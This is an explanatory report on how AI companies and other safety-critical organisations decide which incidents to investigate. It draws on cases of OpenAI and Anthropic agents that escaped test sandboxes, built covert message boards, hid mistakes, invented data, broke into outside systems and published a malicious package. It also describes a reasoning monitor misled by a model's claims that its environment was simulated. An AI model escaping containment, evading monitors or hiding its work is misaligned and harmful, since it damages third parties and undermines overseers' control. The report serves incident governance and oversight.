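# What triggers internal investigation of AI safety incidents: escalation, reputation and external pressure

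## Incidents, investigations and what counts as a trigger

An internal investigation of an AI safety incident is a company's inquiry into an event in which one of its AI systems, or the safeguards around it, caused or could have caused harm. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, now run those models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, write and run code, and sometimes reach the open internet. Agents produce enormous logs containing many events that would worry a careful reader, and staff look closely at only a small share of those events. A trigger is the fact or rule that causes a company to open an investigation it would not otherwise have opened. It may be a written selection rule, a warning that an employee passes to management, exposure by outsiders, concern for the company's reputation, or a legal duty.

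### The basic terms

Anthropic's review of its own tests in July 2026 illustrates most of the terms in this section. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic runs similar tests, in which a model must find information hidden on another machine in a fictional company's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had reached the real internet through a connection that should have been closed. Across those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

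A *signal* is any observation that might show something is wrong. At Anthropic, the earliest signals were transcripts, found on the first day of the review, in which Claude might have been online. A signal can also be much fainter, such as a user's mood worsening during a conversation. Researchers at OpenAI have used AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for these changes in mood, and then to consider whether something ChatGPT did caused them.

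An *incident* is the event behind a signal, if that event caused harm or could have. In one of the Anthropic cases, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. A *near miss* is an incident that could have done serious harm but did not. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes how models tried to compromise outside systems, and only sometimes succeeded, in July tests run and reported by two testing organisations, one of them the UK's AI Security Institute. The failed attempts that could have done serious harm were near misses.

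*Triage* is the first quick judgement of how serious a signal is and who should handle it. OpenAI published a triage scheme in September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a case, which then goes onto one of three tracks: ready for disclosure, minor investigation or larger investigation. *Escalation* means passing a signal to someone with more authority or a wider view. For example, if colleagues overrule an OpenAI employee who wants an incident made public, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership.

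*Containment* stops the immediate problem and does not require understanding the cause. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, a day before it identified the three incidents. PyPI's security systems had already removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour, when nobody at Anthropic knew that the tests could reach the internet.

An *investigation* is a deliberate inquiry into what happened and why, with someone assigned to answer. Investigators at Anthropic later restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw, to find out whether they would still attack. A *look-back review*, such as the July search, checks past records for incidents that everyone missed at the time. *Disclosure* means telling affected parties, authorities or the public. On 27 July, Anthropic notified its testing partner and two of the three affected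 organisations, but could not reach the third. It published its account on 30 July.

### Where one incident ends and another begins

These definitions are broader than some in use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts both alleged harm and near harm. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could have. A failed break-in by an AI agent would therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second. Definitions also matter inside companies because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, they affect what people monitor, report and investigate.

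The number of incidents also depends on how events are grouped. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of public incident records with corporate disclosures, counts one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. Anthropic counted similarly. Four of its six bad runs attacked the same company, so it counted the six runs as three incidents. OpenAI found 27 summaries into which an unreleased model had inserted improper instructions, and reported them as a single case. Counting runs or individual actions would have produced much higher totals at both companies.

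### Kinds of incident, and who receives them

Four kinds of incident matter for what follows, because they tend to reach different people.

A model may misbehave in training or testing, before any customer has used it. For example, while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models hid mistakes and invented missing historical data. OpenAI gives such cases to its safety and alignment teams, which work on misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended. An incident may also harm a third party. The company then has an outside party to notify, and the inquiry usually takes longer. OpenAI expects to put complex third-party cases on its slowest track, and it said the Hugging Face breach would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

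Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model for a harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack. The model may be doing exactly what the person asked. Evidence of misuse tends to come from monitoring accounts and activity after release. A faulty release is a new version that behaves badly towards ordinary customers, and complaints and support tickets may be the first sign of one.

An older division between safety and security runs across these four kinds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that safety work protects people from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for the two, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan.

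Incidents in which agents break into computers don't fit this division well. Claude's break-ins were misbehaviour in testing, harm to third parties and, for the organisations affected, ordinary security breaches. An incident's initial classification may also be wrong. In July Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement after a fuller inquiry found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. If Anthropic had treated the case purely as a badly configured network, the people best able to discover this might never have looked.

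### From event to inquiry

An event normally has to pass through five steps before a company investigates it. A person or a monitoring program notices the event and recognises it as a problem, someone reports it, someone triages it, and someone with the authority opens an inquiry. If any of these steps fails, the company may not investigate the incident.

Many incidents go unnoticed for a long time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a test in October 2025 in which an OpenAI model, unable to find a source to cite, uploaded a file to a public hosting service and cited that. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives a discovery date of 25 May 2026, about seven months later, for what appears to be the same event. Victims may also fail to notice incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the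 break-ins.

A reviewer can see the evidence of an incident and still not recognize it as one. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which scans a model's written reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness, on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The monitor missed the PyPI case even though it had the whole record of the attack. Claude had repeatedly stated in that record that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted those statements and found no real harm.

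Reporting depends more on people. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, escalation by employees, user feedback, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity. Several of these channels work only if someone decides to speak up. Incidents lost at this step are hard to study because there is no report of them.

At triage, an organisation may judge an incident too quickly and by the wrong criterion. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, says that organisations often decide whether to investigate mainly by how bad the consequences were, which does little to prevent a repeat of an event that happened to hurt nobody. It also advises companies to decide beforehand who will make that decision, because everyone is busy with the emergency after a serious accident.

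An investigation can still be too narrow after it opens. Anthropic's first review relied on an automated search by AI agents and overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. One of those transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, in January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Four things a trigger can set off

A single case often has different triggers for detection, for opening an investigation, for widening its scope and for disclosure. The table lists these triggers separately for Anthropic, using the company's own two accounts.

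| What began | What Anthropic did | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Began a look-back review on 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach two days earlier |
| Detection | Identified three incidents on 24 July | The look-back review |
| Disclosure | Told affected parties from 27 July, the public on 30 July | The findings, together with a wish to disclose quickly |
| Wider scope | Extended the search to about 481 million transcripts | The discovery in August of the fourth incident |

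Detection usually prompts an investigation, but here Anthropic started investigating before it had noticed anything wrong in its own tests, and found incidents as a result. The fourth incident came to light differently, when staff came across the overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing its own review. It is fair to say that an outside event triggered Anthropic's investigation, but outsiders found none of the four incidents.

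OpenAI's record shows the same separation. Its review of the Hugging Face breach turned up further cases, which it then began to investigate, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. The trigger for the wider inquiry was therefore an inquiry already under way. OpenAI published six incidents on 16 September, but it had discovered at least three of them as early as 25 May. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company conceded that it often held findings back until it could combine several in one report. Nearly four months of public silence about an incident is therefore poor evidence that the company was not investigating it.

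### Why companies have to select

On 26 September 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which the companies' models had done something an outside evaluator would object to (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites, set up message boards, tried to avoid monitoring and escaped from sandboxes, which are sealed environments for testing. The sources thought the total could grow much larger.

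The figure covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some came from tests that resemble red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. If the sources were counting runs, the number of separate episodes would be smaller. The figure also doesn't imply tens of thousands of investigations in the sense defined above, each with a person assigned to find out why, and much of the work must be sorting cases.

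A small rate is enough to produce such a count. Mills also reported that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox 1.5% of the time. At that rate, 200,000 runs would yield 3,000 attempts and a million runs would yield 15,000. Those figures cover one behaviour in one model, so a total in the tens of thousands is not surprising across more behaviours, more models and a second company. This calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic built those tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping, and ordinary runs should show a lower rate. Serious cases are far rarer. In the July review, six of the 141,006 runs involved real break-ins, or about one in 23,500.

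Finding the few serious cases among the many slight ones takes the most work. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan checked the 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. One minute would also have been too short, since the runs behind the four incidents each contained between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model. According to Asianet Newsable, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly attributed the slow pace of his company's review to the need to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs".

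At this volume, people read only what a filter selects, so the filter's design limits what the company can find. Both of Anthropic's searches looked for internet access, the failure that OpenAI had just disclosed. The first scan would not have flagged a model that hid its mistakes while working entirely offline.

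## How organisations choose which incidents to investigate

Regulators, hospitals and software companies had too few investigators long before AI companies did, and many wrote rules for choosing which incidents to investigate. An organisation can choose based on the harm an event caused, the harm it could have caused, how much investigators are likely to learn, or a fixed list of events that always require an investigation. Most rules combine these approaches. Because the rules differ, an event that one organisation must investigate may never reach an investigator at another.

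### Actual harm

Under an actual-harm rule, an organisation investigates when someone is hurt or something is damaged, usually above a threshold such as a serious injury or a certain financial loss. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute because the harm is visible. It also directs investigators to cases in which victims may be owed an explanation.

Choosing incidents by the harm they caused excludes near misses by definition. It also misses harm that appears late or that nobody connects with the event, and break-ins like Claude's, which the victims may not notice.

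A regulator can reduce the first weakness by setting the threshold below the level of serious harm. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), officials consider their highest level of investigation if someone receives five times the legal limit of radiation, and a smaller inspection if a worker may have received an unplanned dose above 40% of the limit. An unplanned dose of half the limit is legal, but it suggests that the plant's controls failed.

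### Potential harm

A potential-harm rule selects events by what they could have led to. It includes near misses, but someone has to estimate how likely the event was to become a disaster. The NRC estimates this numerically for reactors and uses the result to choose among three kinds of *reactive inspection*, which it opens in response to an event. In ascending order, these are a special inspection, an augmented inspection team and an incident investigation team.

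NRC staff first check the event against eight screening criteria, including multiple failures in the systems meant to control an event, repeated failures of safety equipment, and significant unexpected interactions between systems. If the event meets any of the eight, analysts estimate its *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of damage to the reactor core given what had already gone wrong and which equipment was out of service at the time.

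Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear plant loses grid power and two of its three emergency generators fail to start. The third generator works, and the plant shuts down safely. The core would have been damaged only if the third generator had also failed (a 3% chance), a separate backup cooling system had failed (1%), and grid power had taken a long time to restore (10%). If these events are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

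The NRC's scale for the estimated probability of core damage has five bands, from below 1 in a million to above 1 in 1,000, and the recommended response rises from no additional inspection to an incident investigation team. Neighbouring responses overlap so that managers can allow for uncertainty in the estimate. The NRC's regional office must promptly contact headquarters if the estimate is 1 in 100,000 or more, as it is in this example. If only one generator had failed to start, core damage would have required both of the others to fail, and the estimate would drop to about 9 in 10 million, below the lowest threshold. The visible outcome would be the same, but the estimated probability of core damage is more than 30 times higher in the original example.

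At the NRC, more senior people also decide how to respond to more dangerous incidents. The head of a regional office can open a special inspection alone, but must consult the directors of two headquarters offices if an augmented team might be needed. The executive director for operations decides whether to send an incident investigation team.

Some events don't suit this kind of calculation, so the NRC also lists conditions that can justify an investigation without an estimate. These include an actual intrusion into a plant's protected area and circumstances that are "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". If officials decide against a reactive inspection, they are expected to fill in forms covering every criterion, generally within seven days of the event, so the NRC also has a record of the events it chose not to inspect.

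In practice the rule has led to inspections of events that hurt nobody. NS Energy's *NRC starts special inspection at Farley nuclear power plant* (2014) describes one in which two inspectors went to find out why circuits had failed a test. The circuits were designed to start reactor cooling equipment automatically in certain accidents. The number of inspections has also been manageable. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety 2011* (2012), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, counts 15 special inspections that the NRC reported on in 2011. Many of the events inspected occurred because plant owners had tolerated known safety problems or had not fixed them properly.

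The main weakness of a potential-harm rule is that it depends on an estimate of that harm. The NRC has detailed models of how reactor equipment fails, but it still tells staff to rely on the other criteria when a model is too uncertain. An AI company has no comparable failure rates for an agent with internet access. It would have to judge what the agent might have done next, and two careful people's estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

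### Expected learning

Some organisations investigate the cases where an inquiry should do the most good. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law and receives reports of injuries, work-related diseases and dangerous occurrences. According to HSE's *Decide whether to investigate*, the regulator selects reports where the risk is highest and where it can have the greatest regulatory impact with the resources it has, rather than investigating every one. This standard allows HSE to investigate a minor accident that reveals a widespread danger instead of a serious one with a familiar cause.

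The *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) of England's National Health Service abolished the category of "serious incident", which had required a formal investigation. Each hospital organisation now writes a plan for which kinds of incident it will study and how, based on its own risks and where it expects to learn something new. Some investigations remain compulsory, including those into deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care.

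A rule of this kind can keep an organisation from investigating the same familiar accident repeatedly, but it requires staff to predict what an inquiry will find before anyone has carried it out. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general who audits the programmes of the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that hospital administrators left 12 of 40 reported cases of patient harm uninvestigated because they suspected that each was isolated and unlikely to recur. They may have been right, but part of the purpose of an investigation is to establish whether an event is isolated. This discretion also makes it easy to avoid an unwelcome inquiry, since a manager can always say that there is little to learn.

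### Fixed lists

A fixed list settles the question in advance. If an event is on the list, the organisation investigates, whatever anyone thinks of the likely benefit. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the first edition of the company's handbook on keeping large online services running, describes such a list. A postmortem at Google is a written account of an incident, its causes and the steps that should prevent a repeat. Common triggers include:

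- downtime or poor service that users can see, beyond a set threshold;
- any loss of data;
- intervention by the engineer on call, for example to reverse a release;
- a fix that took longer than a set time;
- a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person discovered the incident by hand.

Only the first two triggers necessarily involve harm. The third includes problems that an engineer stopped early. In one case that Google describes, a new release took down a critical service, and the engineer who had released it reversed the change within four minutes. A rule based only on the length of the outage might have excluded this case, but the reversal is enough to qualify it for investigation. The last trigger covers failures of detection, which gives the company a reason to examine why its alarms did not go off, even when the incident was small.

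Google advises teams to define their criteria for a postmortem before an incident, so that everyone knows when one is necessary. Teams have some flexibility over which criteria they list, and they set their own thresholds.

Civil aviation authorities have less choice about what to investigate. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the UN's aviation agency ICAO sets international standards, requires the country where an accident happens to open an investigation. Accidents include events in which someone aboard is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage. The duty also covers serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kilograms. A *serious incident* is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. The annex's examples include a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre. Countries must therefore investigate some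 near misses, although someone must still judge whether the probability of an accident was high.

A list of triggers makes the decision to investigate depend less on the mood of the moment or the interests of whoever is in charge. But it can miss new kinds of incident, because people can list only what they have seen or imagined. A list written for AI systems in 2024 might well have omitted agents that set up their own message boards. Google and the NRC both allow for unforeseen events. At Google, anyone with a stake in an event can request a postmortem even if no trigger applies, and the NRC can use its criterion for events that are not well enough understood.

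### How outcomes affect the choice

When a rule leaves room for judgement, people can give too much weight to an event's outcome. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated the effect in five studies of undergraduates, published in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one example, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Some versions ended with a successful operation and others with the patient's death. The students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when the result was good, although they had all the information the decision-maker had. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

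These students judged decisions and did not have to choose whether to investigate. Lea's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, is closer to the question of which incidents get investigated. Each participant read three descriptions of healthcare incidents, along with the findings of an investigation. Lea kept the events the same and varied how much harm the patient suffered. When the harm was greater, participants rated an investigation as more important, held staff more responsible and were more likely to recommend punishment, but they did not rate the incident as more avoidable. Participants with expertise in patient safety also showed this bias, but less of it.

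Part of the difference is defensible. A hospital may owe a bereaved family an inquiry that it doesn't owe to a patient who escaped unharmed, even if both inquiries would teach the same lesson. But this obligation doesn't explain why participants held staff more responsible for identical actions. The experiment measured ratings of fictional cases, and a real hospital with a limited budget and many incidents to review may behave differently.

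Observers can also mistake a near miss for a success, which leaves them little reason to ask for an investigation. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), with participants who included NASA staff. They described the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several poor decisions, including skipping an inquiry into a possible design problem. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager in the near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

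In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the pattern in real accident records from US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after earlier accidents, including those of their competitors, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. The study is observational, so other differences between these events might explain part of the result, but it fits the experiment in suggesting that organisations learn from a near miss if people recognise how close it came to disaster.

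This suggests that organisations are most likely to neglect AI near misses that are undramatic. A failed attempt to break into an outside company would alarm most readers, but a run in which an agent obtained a password it should not have had, and happened not to need it, could look normal.

### What hospitals recorded and investigated

US hospitals provide unusually good figures on what organisations overlook, because the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did not rely on the hospitals' own reports. For its 2012 study, outside reviewers had already searched the medical records of a random sample of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each harmful event, meaning recorded it in an incident reporting system. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture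 Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise in 2025 with patients discharged ten years after the first group. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports the 2025 counts.

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
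| Captured by the hospital | 40 | 94 |
| Investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

In the first group, hospitals investigated fewer than one in ten of the harmful events, and changed a policy or practice after fewer than one in fifty. Most events were not investigated because staff never reported them. Hospitals made some kind of inquiry into 70% of the events that staff did report, although this could be just an informal review immediately afterwards.

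Hospitals captured at least 35% of events in the later study, compared with 14% in the earlier one, but part of the apparent improvement may come from counting more sources. The later study included other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, and medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events. The proportion investigated is also uncertain. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives 18%, which is 17 investigations out of all 94 captured events. But the inspector general lacked enough information about 46 of those events, and if hospitals had investigated all 46, the figure would be 67%. Among the 48 events with adequate information, it was 35%.

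Severity made little difference to which events hospitals captured. In the 2012 study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, those that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported events included a fatal case of septic shock and four cases in which patients bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs. Reporting rates for serious and temporary harm did not differ significantly. The later study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

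This is compatible with the research on outcome bias, because participants in the experiments learned about an incident and its outcome together. In practice, an outcome can influence the choice of what to investigate only after someone has connected it with an incident. A nurse who sees a very ill patient get worse, for example, first has to work out that the treatment was responsible.

The explanations for missed events support this reading. According to HHS OIG, administrators thought staff had not regarded 62% of all harmful events in the 2012 study as reportable, often because there was no obvious error, the harm was a known side effect, or that kind of event happened all the time. Staff reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common cause of harm. TechTarget reports that in the 2025 study, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to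 be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease.

The hospitals had similar reasons for not investigating. According to Fierce Healthcare, they believed that the events were not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that the harm was an expected risk of treatment. These beliefs deserve some scepticism because an earlier review of the same patients had judged 43% of the harms preventable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. That figure covers all the harms, so it doesn't show how often hospitals were wrong about the events they declined to investigate.

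A fixed list of events that staff must report would address part of this problem. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews for the 2012 study had such a list for these systems. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies create one, so that staff would not have to decide what counted as harm. The inspector general estimated that if staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly reported, the share of events captured would have risen from 14% to 38%. The other 62% would still have gone unreported because staff did not think of them as incidents.

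### Whether near misses would swamp investigators

The usual objection to investigating near misses is that they vastly outnumber serious accidents, so investigating every one would leave no time for the cases that matter. Experience in the English health service offers some support for this worry. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to* (2025), a review in a patient safety journal, recounts how critics came to see incident reporting as an industry in its own right, in which services "collect too much and do too little".

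The simplest alternative to fully investigating every near miss is to examine a random sample. To study harm in hospitals, the inspector general's office randomly selected 785 of the almost one million Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then excluded five whose hospitals were already under investigation. Nurses and medical coders screened the records of the remaining 780 and passed 420 cases to physicians, who identified 302 harmful events. The sample included fewer than one patient in a thousand, but it was enough for the office to estimate that 27% of all these patients had been harmed, and later to show that hospitals' own systems missed most of the harm. Random sampling also avoids the main weakness of staff reports, which is that someone has to notice a problem first.

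Random sampling works much less well for rare events. In Anthropic's July review, a random sample of 785 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the six with real break-ins. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have needed to sample around 55,000 runs. An AI company could reasonably use random samples to learn how often its models hide mistakes or exceed their instructions, but it would need a targeted search to find rare, serious cases.

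Grouping similar events is another way to save effort. In the 2012 hospital study, only five reported events led to changes in policy or practice, three of them through a joint review of several events. These numbers are too small to show that joint reviews work better, but an event can clearly contribute to a change without an investigation of its own. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* uses the method on a larger scale, sorting the triggers of outages in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of software set off 37% of the outages and changes to settings another 31%, while hardware accounted for 2%. Google could not have learned from any single postmortem that it should concentrate on how it makes changes.

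Grouping reports causes delay. Hospital staff had entered 11 of the 40 reported events in specialised systems, such as logs for infections or wounds. In most of these cases, the central safety team learned of the event only from a periodic summary. One hospital's team could not see a patient's pressure ulcer in the records until the end of the month. A serious event can go unnoticed in a category of minor ones for weeks, so someone still needs to look at least briefly at each report when it arrives.

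A quick first screen can help organisations choose which incidents to investigate, provided that it does not discard the wrong ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists ten kinds of event that generally need no evaluation for a reactive inspection, such as a straightforward reactor shutdown or an instrument that a routine test finds out of calibration, unless other problems contributed to the event or complicated it. The NRC has a separate screen that removes minor inspection findings before detailed analysis. To check that this screen would not remove findings of proven importance, NRC staff went back to the events of 1996 that could have led to severe core damage, 14 of which had an estimated probability above 1 in a million.

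An AI company can likewise test its filters on incidents it already knows about, but the test covers only the range of incidents in that set.

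## How a warning travels upward inside a company, and where it stops

A warning that gets through a company's filters still has to reach someone who can act on it. The first person to see it is often an engineer on call or a researcher reading transcripts, who knows only some of the facts and may have no authority to stop a test. That person can drop the matter, deal with it or pass it on. The next person usually gets a shorter account and has the same choice, so the warning can stop at any step.

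### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

Each person can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false alarm, which interrupts harmless work, and the other is a miss, which lets a serious problem continue. Let *p* be the probability that a signal reflects a serious problem, *L* the loss if nobody acts on a serious problem, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless test. If stopping the test prevents the loss, the company should stop it when

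*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless stop costs $20,000 and a break-in at another company costs $2 million. The company should then stop the test whenever the chance of a break-in is above about 1%, even if the test is 98% likely to be harmless. The engineer on call may apply a different threshold without meaning to. If the engineer expects a miss to cause four times as much personal trouble as a needless stop, the same formula gives a threshold of 20%. The engineer would then let the test continue after a signal with a 5% chance of being serious, even though the company's figures justify a stop.

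When serious incidents are rare, most alarms are false. Anthropic's July review found real break-ins in six of about 141,000 runs. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 236 would have been real. Stopping the test at every alarm would waste money, but ignoring them all would miss the break-ins, so the best choice is often to have someone look more closely. At the invented figures above, each alarm represents an expected loss of about $8,500, which justifies spending $500 of someone's time to check it.

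A warning is also less likely to reach the top when it has to pass through more people. If four people in turn each pass on a real warning 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time, even though none of them is especially careless. A second, independent route of the same length would raise the chance to 65%. A second route through the same team would help less, because colleagues tend to share assumptions about what is normal, so their judgements are rarely independent.

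### What people at OpenAI knew before they found the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026. It is the fullest account of who at the company knew what, but in it OpenAI is describing its own mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed the models' behaviour separately.

The agents were not supposed to have open internet access. They could use an internal server that supplied software packages, and from May onwards they misused it to leave messages for one another and get online. The table shows what people knew at each stage and whether detection, an investigation, a wider scope or disclosure followed.

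| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Detection only |
| 27 June | Security responders traced an alert to agents in a test of hacking ability, and found the message board | A brief investigation, after which the test continued |
| 4–5 July | Responders dealing with a server failure found that someone had taken control of the server | A fuller investigation, and containment |
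| 7 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or its importance | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI had noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's public notice that someone had broken in | An inquiry into whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Responders traced a new alert to the same kind of test, but saw no link to Hugging Face | A new investigation and, within hours, containment |
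| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found the link | A wider investigation, and public disclosure the next day |

The team that noticed the problem in late May had seen both behaviours that later made the breach possible. Neither the technical report nor OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, identifies this team or states whether it told anyone. Some OpenAI staff knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes that knowledge to OpenAI as a whole. The people who led the response to the server failure almost six weeks later did not know about the message board.

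The agents that built a new message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. A response in late May might therefore have closed the route to the internet and changed what the model learned.

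On 27 June the warning came closer to stopping the test. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, and responders correctly traced it to agents that were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that stopping the test was not necessary. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but activity that resembled an attack may have seemed innocent because the test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can hack. The responders also seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before. OpenAI first reports finding evidence of this on 5 July.

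The July inquiry began with an outage. Heavy use by agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July, and responders noticed the suspicious activity while restoring it. The misbehaviour had been going on for weeks, and a brief earlier inquiry had judged part of it tolerable. If the agents had put less load on the server, OpenAI might not have looked again so soon. An outage is easier to escalate than strange behaviour because everyone can see it, someone is responsible for fixing it, and nobody has to work out what the agents were trying to do.

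Responders treated what they found as a security compromise. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the vulnerability they had identified, told the software's developer and rebuilt the server. These were sensible containment steps, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. But the staff responsible had not understood why the agents were communicating, or that the agents had been online. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

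OpenAI and Hugging Face also each held information that the other lacked, and neither could have linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents as quickly alone. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer that might have lost data. OpenAI does not describe checking at that point whether its own agents were responsible. Two days after that contact, an alert about unusual account activity led responders to begin stopping the tests, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of OpenAI's server appeared in its own evidence.

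OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how serious the missed warnings were. The company concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but writes in the summary that they "should have". It made both judgements in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its on-call staff handled that June, or how many of those proved harmless, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of 27 June was careless or typical of decisions that usually turned out well.

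OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert had already arrived in June, two weeks before the breach, and people looked into it, so a faster alert would have made little difference unless they had also decided differently. The company has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

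### Events that fit no category

OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. The events of June and July support this. Security staff could see that a server was compromised, but an alignment researcher would have been more likely to ask why agents on separate tasks were cooperating. A researcher who saw an agent get online might have treated it as cheating on a task rather than a weakness in the company's security.

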